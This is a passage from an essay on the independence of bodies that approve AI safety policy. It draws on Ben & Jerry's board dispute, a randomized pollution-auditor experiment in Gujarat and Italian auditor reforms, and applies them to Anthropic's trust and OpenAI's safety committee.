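The evidence on that point is mixed. Zinger's position improved, but he did not receive the English trademarks. The dispute also produced a promise of at least $20 million for Palestinian farmers over ten years. Fried and Reiter describe the payments as money the directors extracted from Unilever, but the directors could reasonably count them as a gain for the mission. Fried and Reiter also note that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. If the board's account is accurate, the Waterbury factory was an earlier success.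 But the board itself was lost, along with any objections those directors might have made later.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames the parent company's unchecked power and argues that the law should give a parent duties towards a subsidiary with a social purpose. On this view, Unilever defeated the mission by going around the board, and the guardians needed more protection. Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same events, and one company's experience is not enough to tell which remedy would work better.

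Some investors regard the mission as an asset rather than a cost. Before Magnum's first annual meeting in May 2026, 17 funds asked the company how it would protect the board's independence. One of them, NorthStar, said the social mission gave the brand its value, according to RetailDetail's *Les militants et les investisseurs se font entendre lors de l'assemblée générale*. Magnum disagreed with NorthStar's criticism and said it remained committed to an independently led board. Together, the funds held at least $1.3 million of Magnum's shares, too little to put much pressure on management.

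The reply to Fried and Reiter is limited because a costly decision may have little to do with the mission. Directors who choose their successors can gradually adopt causes that the founders never considered, and no outsider can correct them. A more precise mission would make such drift easier to recognise, but it could also prevent directors from responding to an unforeseen danger.

A guardian also has to consider what it will lose if the owner removes it. Suppose it can win one small dispute a year for the next 20 years, each worth 1 to the mission. It could also win a large dispute now, worth 5, but there is a 50% chance that the owner would then replace it with people who never object. The expected loss of 10 exceeds the gain of 5, so the guardian should give way. An owner who understands this can get what it wants in disputes of that size. If the chance of removal were below 25%, or the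 dispute were worth more than 10, the guardian should fight. For a body that oversees AI safety, a single release could be so dangerous that blocking it would justify losing its seats.

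## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies with more independent boards usually differ from others in many ways, so comparing them leaves the effect of independence uncertain. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided much of this problem by randomly choosing which factories would lose the right to select and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same emissions.

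### Auditors whom the factories chose

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, seemed to have failed. Factories like those in the experiment had to hire a certified private audit firm each year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to both the factory and the regulator.

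As safeguards, the court barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify any firm that filed inaccurate reports. But the factory still chose the auditor and paid the fee, so a reputation for leniency could bring a firm more work.

The fees suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not act on them, but lost the case.

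### The new terms

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The 240 factories in the control group stayed under the ordinary system, and the other 233 came under new terms.

| | Ordinary system | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The factory pays, on average 24,000 rupees | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
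| Re-checks | None that affect the auditor | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee did not change.

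Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of control factories, which let the researchers compare the accuracy of auditors in the two groups. The results of these re-checks did not affect auditors' pay. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the factories to see whether it had fallen.

### What the auditors reported

The difference was especially large for airborne particles. In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of readings exceeded the legal limit, while the re-checks put the figure at 59%. The auditors also reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. A reading just below the limit kept the factory from being penalized, and an auditor could make one up without paying for a measurement.

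The table gives results for all pollutants combined. The figures for the new terms are calculated from the study's estimates. The last row assumes that the re-checks were correct and that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Ordinary system | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
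| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that auditors missed or hid | 65% | 14% |

The last row corresponds to *p* in the formula for correlated judgement, the probability that a body approves something it should refuse. The new terms cut this probability by more than three-quarters without adding an auditor. A second audit under the ordinary system would probably have reduced it much less, because the factory would have chosen and paid the second auditor too.

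Advance notice of audits seems to explain little of the gap in the control group. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so even an honest auditor might record less pollution than a surprise visitor would. But factories under the new terms had the same notice, and the gap nearly disappeared for them.

Some false reporting continued under the new terms. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Between a quarter and a third of the factories filed no report in a given year, though the rate was similar in both groups. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of factories that did not report, the estimated drop in false reports of compliance was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

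### The same firms under different terms

The new terms did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time (nine of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if it came from a factory under the new terms. The difference across all firms was similar, at 15 points. Dirtier factories do not explain the difference either, since re-checks found the factories under the new terms slightly cleaner than those in the control group.

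The evidence is weaker when measured by the gap between an audit firm's readings and the re-checks, which covered far fewer factories. The estimated improvement within firms was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for all firms, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). An audit firm could also employ several teams and might have sent more careful people to the factories where it expected re-checks. The comparison therefore shows that an organisation can behave differently when its terms of appointment change, and probably that many of the same people can too.

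The Gujarat case bears on two of the four suggested sources of congruence: who appoints a body's members and who funds it. An auditor who wanted to stay in business had a reason to please the factory when the factory chose and paid the auditor, and much less reason when it did not. Replacing the members of a compliant body may therefore achieve little if the new members depend on the same people for their appointments and pay.

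### Which part of the package worked

All the factories under the new terms received the same package, because Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each part contributed, but they argue that some parts would have done little alone. If the fee had risen without re-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money or shared it with the factory. With re-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors more work. If auditors had been randomly assigned without a higher fee, many could not have paid for proper measurements.

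Auditors under the new terms reported more pollution from the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the first three parts had an effect without the fourth. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a downward trend. This suggests that the bonus also helped, but it began for all these auditors at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise.

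Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked became more accurate at control factories, perhaps because they began to expect checks there too. Extra income alone probably doesn't explain the main result, because firms that worked in both groups received that income and still filed less accurate reports on control factories. The extra pay averaged 21,000 rupees, which was less than the estimated 26,000 rupees in added costs for an auditor who started taking measurements.

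The experiment therefore supports combining independent selection, independent payment and checks on the auditors' work. It does not show that a company would get a similar result by adopting only one of these measures, such as a separate budget for its safety committee.

### How the factories responded

Pollution at the factories under the new terms fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories. Part of the estimate comes from a few control factories with extremely high readings, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped. However, Duflo and colleagues found other evidence that those readings were genuine.

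The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Only the worst polluters responded to more honest reports, probably because only their owners expected serious punishment. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases when its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

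More frequent inspections were less effective. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe another experiment in Gujarat, in which factories became more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet the regulator was no more likely to identify the most extreme polluters.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They call these figures tentative because their estimate of the cost of reducing pollution includes only equipment, and the value of cleaner air and water in Gujarat is uncertain.

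### Measuring pollution and approving a safety policy

A pollution reading has a correct answer that someone else can check within days. A safety committee that approves a loosening has to judge whether a safeguard is still necessary, and a mistake may take years to discover, if anyone discovers it at all. An outsider could repeat a test of an AI model and compare the results, but no similar measurement would show whether the committee set the right standard. Paying for accuracy would therefore be hard to copy. If a company paid committee members for agreeing with a second panel, they might try to guess what the panel thought.

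The auditors also had no veto. Like a body with a consultation right, they supplied information, and the regulator decided whether to punish the factory. They were more like the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports than like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic selects those reviewers, as the factories selected their auditors, though the trust must approve the choice.

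False reporting in Gujarat was largely a problem of incentives, since auditors who took no measurements must have known that their reports were unreliable. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about honest mistakes from shared information or professional culture.

Random assignment also requires several qualified people to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and a newly assigned firm could learn what it needed in a few visits. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn a client's business, as in financial accounting. Longer assignments would suit a safety committee better, but they would give members more time to adopt the company's assumptions. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, the benefits might have faded after two years if the people re-checking the auditors' work had begun to collude with them.

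### Random assignment after the experiment

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, new software matches auditors with factories, so neither they nor the regulator can influence the choice. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the regulator was still assigning auditors at random in April 2020.

It is less clear how Gujarat changed the payments. J-PAL describes a fixed fee that factories must pay for an audit, while a project report on Grantome describes central payment of all auditors. Both could be right if factories pay the fee into a common fund. A fixed fee would stop factories from bargaining over the price of a favourable report even if they paid auditors directly.

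In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from having family or financial ties to the businesses they audit. But under another clause, an auditor's duties include audits assigned by a business, and the rules do not explain how this fits with random assignment. The rules also leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that they therefore do not address conflicts of interest that arise from payment.

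Under the same rules, a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's. An official could use this power to correct a biased audit or to set aside an accurate one. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* adds that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, which would make such a decision harder for outsiders to notice. Enforcement may also be difficult because nearly half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025, according to Mongabay India.

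Italy tried random assignment in a setting where auditors need more judgement. Until 2011, mayors appointed the auditors who examined their towns' budgets. A reform then introduced random assignment, which reached different towns at different times. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this staggered timing to estimate the reform's effects, and finds that towns improved their budget balances and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. This evidence is less direct than Gujarat's, because a healthier budget doesn't prove the audits became more accurate.

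The improvement was larger in towns where mayors had been most likely to have influence over their auditors, and in towns where the new auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off between bias and information. A random draw can remove an auditor who is too close to the mayor, but it can also replace someone who understands the town's finances with someone who doesn't.

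## Which selection rules produce bodies that disagree

A random draw is one of several ways to stop companies and governments from picking the people who restrain them. The table compares eight bodies by who controls their seats, money and information, and by whether they have blocked anything.

| Body | Who appoints | Who can remove | Source of money | Main source of facts | Professional circle | Has it blocked anything? |
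|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Bundesrat | State governments | State governments | The states | State ministries | Politicians | Yes, including Kohl's tax reform |
| German Constitutional Court | Both chambers, by two-thirds | No government, for 12 years | The state | Opposing sides in each case | Lawyers | Yes, including the wealth tax |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | The trustees, at yearly elections | No stake in profits | Company briefings | Mixed: finance, law, security, science | Nothing known |
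| OpenAI's safety committee | Foundation board | Foundation board | A foundation with a large stake in the company | Company staff | Mixed: business, military, AI research | Two formal delays |
| Oracle's special committee | Oracle's board | Shareholders, as directors | Hourly fees from Oracle | Interviews by its own lawyers | One university | No, it sided with the accused |
| Danish foundation boards | Usually their own members | The regulator, for gross violations | Fixed fees | Often the company's directors | Often the company's own board | No record of vetoes |
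| Ben & Jerry's independent directors, to 2025 | Their own members | Their own members | A company that Unilever owned | Staff who reported to Unilever's chosen chief executive | Partly activism | By their account, a factory closure |
| Gujarat auditors, ordinary terms | The factory | The factory, by hiring someone else | The factory | Their own readings, if taken | Audit firms | No veto, missed 65% of violations |
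| Gujarat auditors, new terms | A random draw | The factory has no say | A central fund | Their own readings | Audit firms | No veto, missed 14% of violations |

The Bundesrat and the Constitutional Court have the clearest records of blocking what a government wanted, and the federal government cannot appoint or remove their members on its own. Gujarat's factories hired and paid their own auditors, who missed or hid most violations. OpenAI's safety committee fits neither pattern well. The board that appoints its members shares most of its own members with the company's board. The committee has still delayed two models, but perhaps only because it noticed gaps in the tests.

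Conflict affected the members of these bodies differently. German judges kept their seats after ruling against the wealth tax. Ben & Jerry's directors lost theirs when the company's owner changed the rules, and three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman left the board soon afterwards.

Most of the company bodies got their facts from the people they were supposed to restrain. But even good information doesn't make a body independent if its members have divided loyalties. Oracle's committee had its own lawyers, and the court still doubted its independence because of its members' ties to Stanford.

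These cases cannot show how often each arrangement works, because a body that changes decisions quietly leaves little evidence of having done so, as with the Ben & Jerry's factory.

### The range of candidates

Suppose the safety policy is at 8 on the strictness scale and the board proposes 5. A trustee refuses only if her ideal point is above 6.5, halfway between the two. Suppose also that she is fully independent, with no shares in the company, no friends there and no hope of another term. Whether she refuses still depends on the views of the people the appointers chose her from.

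If the candidates' ideal points are spread evenly from 4 to 7, a sixth of that range lies above 6.5, so the chance of a refusal is about 17%. The table gives the same calculation for two other ranges and for a trust whose five members are each chosen separately.

| Range of candidates' ideal points | A single trustee refuses | A majority of five refuses | At least one of five refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
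| 4 to 7 | 17% | 4% | 60% |
| 0 to 10 | 35% | 24% | 88% |
| 6 to 10 | 88% | 98% | Over 99% |

Majority voting exaggerates the pool's tendency. Five independent trustees from the range of 4 to 7 are less likely to block the change than one trustee from that range, because three of the five would have to be unusually strict to block it.

The disagreement must also be on the strict side. Of candidates spread from 0 to 10, half want a policy looser than the board's 5. Another 15% are between 5 and 6.5, so they are stricter than the board but still approve. Candidates between 0 and 3 are 3.5 points from the board on average, further away than candidates between 6 and 10, but they would never block a loosening. If independence were measured by distance alone, the candidates between 0 and 3 would count as the more independent group.

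This difficulty is rare in corporate law. When a controlling shareholder sells a warehouse to his company, a higher price hurts the other shareholders, so anyone they choose has a reason to resist it. No such group automatically wants a stricter AI safety policy. Public investors have different interests from a company's founders, but they might prefer faster releases.

### Who chooses the members

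Having separate appointers helps only if they want different things, and this was more often the case for Germany's two chambers than for Italy's. In American state legislatures, the estimated effect of disagreement between chambers is small. For a safety policy, the appointers would have to be people who would be harmed if a safeguard failed and would gain little from an early release. Nobody has tested having such appointers at an AI company.

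Outside organisations, such as universities or scientific academies, can change the pool by nominating candidates before the company chooses, but the effect depends on the length of the list. If an academy nominates one candidate from the range of 0 to 10 and the company must accept her, there is a 35% chance that she will refuse the move to 5. If the academy nominates five and the company chooses the most permissive, that trustee will refuse only if all five stand above 6.5, and the chance falls to about 0.5%. Even if the candidates all come from between 6 and 10, there is about a 50% chance that a list of five will include someone who approves the move.

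A right to reject nominees has a similar effect. If the company can reject anyone above 8, a trustee otherwise drawn from the full range refuses the loosening 19% of the time instead of 35%. German parties must choose judges both sides can accept, which keeps out extreme candidates but also stops a government from filling the court with its own. A company that can reject nominees can also keep out candidates it dislikes, but the public gets less in return because the company is the party that needs restraint.

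Random assignment has the strongest evidence, although the Gujarat experiment tested it only together with central payment and re-checks. It would stop a company from choosing the most lenient of 50 qualified people as a trustee, but it wouldn't change who is in the pool. If 40 of the 50 would approve loosening the policy, a single random draw would still pick one of them four times out of five.

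### Keeping a seat after a disagreement

A ban on shared membership prevents one person from casting two of the votes that a change requires. The Danish evidence for such a ban concerns profits and is weak for separate boards alone. Companies can respond by choosing outsiders with social ties to management, as some American companies did for their audit committees after 2002. A complete ban may also leave a body poorly informed, which could explain why Danish companies with a small overlap did best.

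A member serving a long, non-renewable term gains nothing by pleasing whoever would grant a second one, and she may still be in office after her appointers have left, as German judges often are. Coles and colleagues found a similar advantage in independent directors appointed before the chief executive.

Members who serve long terms may slowly adopt the company's outlook. Suppose trustees start at positions between 6 and 10, and each moves a quarter of a point a year towards the board's position at 5.

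| Years in office | Range of ideal points | Chance that a trustee refuses a move from 8 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to 10 | 88% |
| 4 | 5 to 9 | 63% |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 38% |

At that rate, most of the benefit of a strict pool is gone after eight years. The rate is invented, and a company would need to know its own to choose a sensible term length. Staggered terms would at least ensure that some trustees were always recent arrivals.

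Anthropic's trustees don't depend on management for re-election, but their terms last only a year, so a trustee who angers her colleagues can soon lose her seat. A single strict trustee is therefore less secure than a strict majority.

Members who can be removed only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or neglect, cannot be dismissed over a disagreement. But Magnum did not need to dismiss any of Ben & Jerry's independent directors, because it could change the rules on who could serve. A drafter would therefore also have to require the members' consent to changing the eligibility rules, changing the size of the board or abolishing the body.

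Anthropic's trust faces the last of these risks. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model.

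The seven founders have worked together for years and may well agree, so requiring all seven approvals may be a lower barrier than it looks. Suppose each is 80% likely to favour dissolution in a serious dispute. If they judge separately, all seven favour it 21% of the time. If they share one judgement four times out of five, and judge separately otherwise, that rises to 68%. Requiring unanimity protects the trust mainly if at least one founder tends to side with it.

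### Money and mandate

Endowed funding gives a body money that the company cannot withhold. Its members can then hire their own experts and have less to fear from refusing approval. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation had no such protection when Unilever cut off its money. The evidence from Gujarat also supports separate payment, though only as part of a package of changes.

The type of assets in a foundation's endowment matters as much as the amount. The OpenAI Foundation owns stock in OpenAI, which gives it a reason to avoid delays. An endowment in government bonds or a broad share index would not. Even then, the foundation's judgement might not be independent if its trustees spent the money on permanent staff who came to identify with the company, as may have happened at some Danish foundations.

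A mandate to veto only loosenings reduces the harm members can do if they are more permissive than the board, but it doesn't make members disagree. Suppose the policy is at 4, the board wants to raise it to a stricter 7, and a trustee prefers 5. She accepts nothing above 6, so with a general veto she could block the change. If she may veto only loosenings, the board can adopt 7 without her approval.

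The narrower mandate also makes it harder for a guardian to use its veto for causes its founders never considered, which critics say happened at Ben & Jerry's. No study has isolated the effect of such a limit. The limit also depends on a definition of loosening, which may be unclear when a company makes its security rules stricter and its tests less demanding in one package. The body could decide which changes fall under its veto, with an outside arbitrator for disputes.

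Legal duties are a poor substitute for any of these rules. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation whose special committee had approved a deal that gave two lenders control. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the law protects such directors when they balance profit against other interests, provided that they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and do not act wholly unreasonably. A committee that shares management's outlook but has no financial conflict would normally meet that standard, so courts will seldom correct a mistake in choosing its members.

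### A second body or a higher threshold

A company could get some of the same protection without creating another institution by requiring more votes on its board. On the board with ideal points at 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9, five directors favour a move from 8 to 5. The move passes if the rule requires four or five votes, but if the rule requires six, the two strictest directors can block it together.

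If Anthropic required five of seven votes to loosen a safety policy, the three directors whom the trust elects without anyone's consent could block a loosening by voting together. The seventh seat, which needs the nominating committee's consent, would no longer decide the outcome. But if the threshold also applied to tightening, the founders' three directors could block any stricter policy.

The same reform would do less at OpenAI. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the other two could block a proposal only if it needed ten votes. If every release needed four votes on the five-member safety committee, those two would have a veto. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to intervene to stop it. Requiring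 four votes for the committee's decisions would therefore make it harder to stop a model, because a higher threshold helps people block a change only when the change needs votes to go ahead.

A higher threshold also gives no protection when one person or group picks the entire board. If all seven directors stand at 5, even a unanimity rule lets the policy fall to 5. A second body with its own appointers could still refuse. It can also study a proposal before hearing what the directors think, whereas a board's strict minority has seen the same papers and presentation as the other directors.

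A threshold costs less than a second body, though, and avoids disputes about which body has authority. It seems the better choice for a board whose members already come from different appointers, as Anthropic's do. Where a company's owner or chief executive can replace the minority, a second body offers more protection, provided they cannot replace its members too.

### What disagreement costs

The most obvious drawback is deadlock. A strict body may keep a rule after the reason for it has disappeared, so staff waste time on tests. Suppose new research shows that a policy of 6 now gives the protection that once required 8. A trustee at 9 who believes the research should move to about 7 and accept 6. If she doesn't trust the people who present it, she stays at 9 and refuses. Independent information can therefore prevent some deadlocks as well as some mistakes.

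Deadlock doesn't always preserve the stricter rule. Germany stopped collecting its wealth tax because parliament did not reform it after the Constitutional Court's ruling. A safety policy that expires unless every body renews it could lapse in the same way. Vetoes also don't explain every outdated policy. For example, there is no sign that anyone blocked OpenAI's overdue update to its Preparedness Framework.

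Selecting for independence can also exclude people who understand the subject. For example, a strict ban on past ties to AI companies would have kept Paul Christiano off OpenAI's committee, though his published views suggest that he is among its stricter members. Past employment shows where someone may have picked up her assumptions, but it does not reliably predict what she will refuse. Italian towns with randomly assigned auditors improved their budgets more when the auditors had more expertise.

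The least visible drawback of an independent body is that managers may tell it less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) analyses a board that both advises a chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also monitor him more closely. An independent board monitors more strictly, so he may keep more from it. A board friendly to management can therefore be the best choice, even for shareholders who want effective oversight.

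An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to a safety committee. Suppose management discovers problems that should each stop a release. A friendly committee hears about 90% of them but acts on only 40% of those it hears about. A strict committee acts on every problem it hears about, but management tells it about only 30% of them.

| | Friendly committee | Strict committee |
|---|---|---|
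| Management reports the problem | 90% | 30% |
| The committee acts once it knows | 40% | 100% |
| The release stops, if management is the only source | 36% | 30% |
| The release stops, if outside testers find half of what management withholds | 38% | 65% |

When management is the only source of information, the friendly committee stops slightly more bad releases than the strict one. Outside testers barely help the friendly committee, because it already hears about most problems and ignores many of them, but they let the strict committee stop more than twice as many bad releases. A company that appoints stricter members without giving them another source of information could therefore weaken its oversight.

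How far the model applies depends on whether management can withhold information. A chief executive of an ordinary company knows things about a possible merger that no rule would force him to disclose. A safety committee, by contrast, can demand specified test results, and OpenAI's agreements entitle Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, to the information that the company's directors receive. But someone has to choose which tests to run and how to describe doubtful results, and a written right to information only partly covers those choices. Tasha McCauley testified that OpenAI's directors lacked confidence in what they were told. Her testimony shows that the problem can arise in practice, though it doesn't show that the directors' independence caused it.

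In the model, management also has a reason to be open with a body that gives good advice. A committee with technical skill may learn more than an equally strict committee without it, because engineers want its help. In *Is a friendly board a better board?* (2006), Renée Adams describes the dual role of advising and monitoring as a complication in countries such as the United States and Australia, where a single board does both. A company could separate the two roles by letting one group of experts advise its engineers in confidence while another group decides on releases. The second group would then need its own access to test results, since the advisers could not pass on what they heard.

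*Asking Directors about their Dual Roles* (Adams, 2009) later used a large survey of directors about both roles to examine whether giving advice encourages the exchange of information. Directors cannot report what management never told them, which limits any survey of this kind.

### Why a lack of refusals proves little

A company that expects a refusal will usually change its proposal first, so even many years without a refusal can indicate strong disagreement.

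Suppose the board wants to move the policy from 8 to 5. It isn't sure whether the trust will accept 5 or refuse anything below 6, and it can't make a second proposal if the trust refuses. If the board proposes 6, it gets 6, one point from what it wants. If it proposes 5 and the trust refuses, the policy stays at 8, three points away. The board should propose 5 only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the trust will accept.

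A board that is 80% sure will therefore propose 5 and be refused one time in five, while a board that is only 50% sure will propose 6 and never be refused. In this example, the trust refuses only when the board wrongly expects it to agree, so a trust known to be strict never has to refuse anything.

Outsiders consequently need other evidence, and several kinds are available in principle.

| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
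|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissents | None public | None public from the committee |
| Proposals withdrawn or amended | None public | Two formal requests for delay, details secret |
| Refusals | None public | No public case of a refusal over management's objection |
| Turnover after conflict | Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, which loops presumes was due to a conflict of interest | Three directors left after the 2023 dismissal |
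| Overlap in employers, boards and funders | Trustees mostly from outside the industry | Nine of eleven Foundation directors also on the company's board |

Amended proposals are the most informative, because they show influence that is hidden when management anticipates a body's objections. If a company published the first and last drafts of each policy change, with the approving body's comments, readers could see whether the text became stricter and at whose request. Even this record would need careful reading, because management could soften a proposal before writing the first draft, or include an extreme demand that it planned to drop later.

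Dissents are easier to understand but also easier to suppress. A body that values a united front may settle its disputes in private, and members who expect their dissents to be published may write them for the public. A dissent also shows only that one member disagreed. If votes are consistently four to one, the majority may still want exactly what management wants.

Turnover is useful evidence because it is hard to hide. If members who refused something leave within months while those who approved stay, the members probably disagreed and probably lacked protection. The reason for the conflict also matters. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, so we can infer little from the 2023 departures about how strict those directors were.

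Overlap is the easiest to count, since biographies and tax filings list many employers and donors. Christiano's career shows that overlap alone can't establish whether approvals are separate. But if most members of three approving bodies have worked for the same few organisations, an observer should want stronger evidence from the other tests before treating their approvals as separate.

Members' earlier statements can show what they thought before a vote, which none of these records does. Christiano published his view of OpenAI's safety risks when he joined its board. If trustees generally stated their views on the main questions before a proposal arrived, outsiders could compare those views with the trustees' eventual votes. Steady movement towards management's position would suggest that management had either persuaded the members or absorbed them into its way of thinking, and the members'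 stated reasons might help to tell which.

The most revealing cases will be those where caution is expensive. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test of Anthropic's commitment to the public benefit will come when that benefit becomes costly. An approving body that insists only on cheap precautions may want no more caution than management does.

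### Recent changes at AI companies

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the two attorneys general limit the overlap between its boards, but the Foundation's board still chooses its own members and the committee's. The agreements don't widen the pool of candidates or set fixed terms for committee members. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement gave stronger protection than earlier plans for the nonprofit, though directors who also sit on the company's board might find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

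Anthropic's preparations for its share offering gave the founders somewhat more power over appointments. The first draft of its prospectus contained no special share for them, but a later amendment added one with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The trust used to elect four directors outright and now elects three. Jesse Fried of Harvard told DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering the company's governance. Whether he is right depends on the seventh director, because if the nominating committee refuses strict candidates for that seat, the trust has lost its majority on the questions where it needs one.

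The criteria for trustees concern expertise more than strictness. Financial Express reports that the revised prospectus mentions AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. People with those backgrounds could fall anywhere on the scale of strictness. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models, according to Anthropic. That gives him knowledge of the subject from outside the company, but it doesn't show which loosenings he would reject. In an interview with Stokel-Walker, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

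When the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan as a director, Anthropic emphasised that he shared its belief in AI's potential for health care and had overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines. Companies naturally emphasise shared beliefs when they introduce a director. His experience with demanding regulators is more relevant to whether he would restrain management, but he could have learned from it either to respect strict tests or to get products through them.

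Fried and Reiter prefer a trust that investors can end, which addresses the opposite danger of a guardian that does too much. By the criteria here, that power weakens the guardian's protection against removal just when a disagreement becomes expensive. It would do less damage if investors could use it only after a long delay, so that they could correct a persistently misguided guardian but couldn't reverse a single unwelcome refusal.

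According to thezvi, Anthropic also intends to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would examine its work from inside the company. They could provide the independent facts that a strict committee needs. But if Anthropic chooses and pays the evaluators, they will have some of the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors under the ordinary system. The trust could address that weakness by selecting them from a list the company did not write and paying them from its own budget. The evaluators' reports would also have to go directly to the trust, before management could revise them.

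A more modest proposal from loops is that Anthropic publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement. Outsiders could then check whether the trustees can choose directors freely, who can remove them, and whether any contract already commits their votes. Publication would not change who sits on the trust or what they want.
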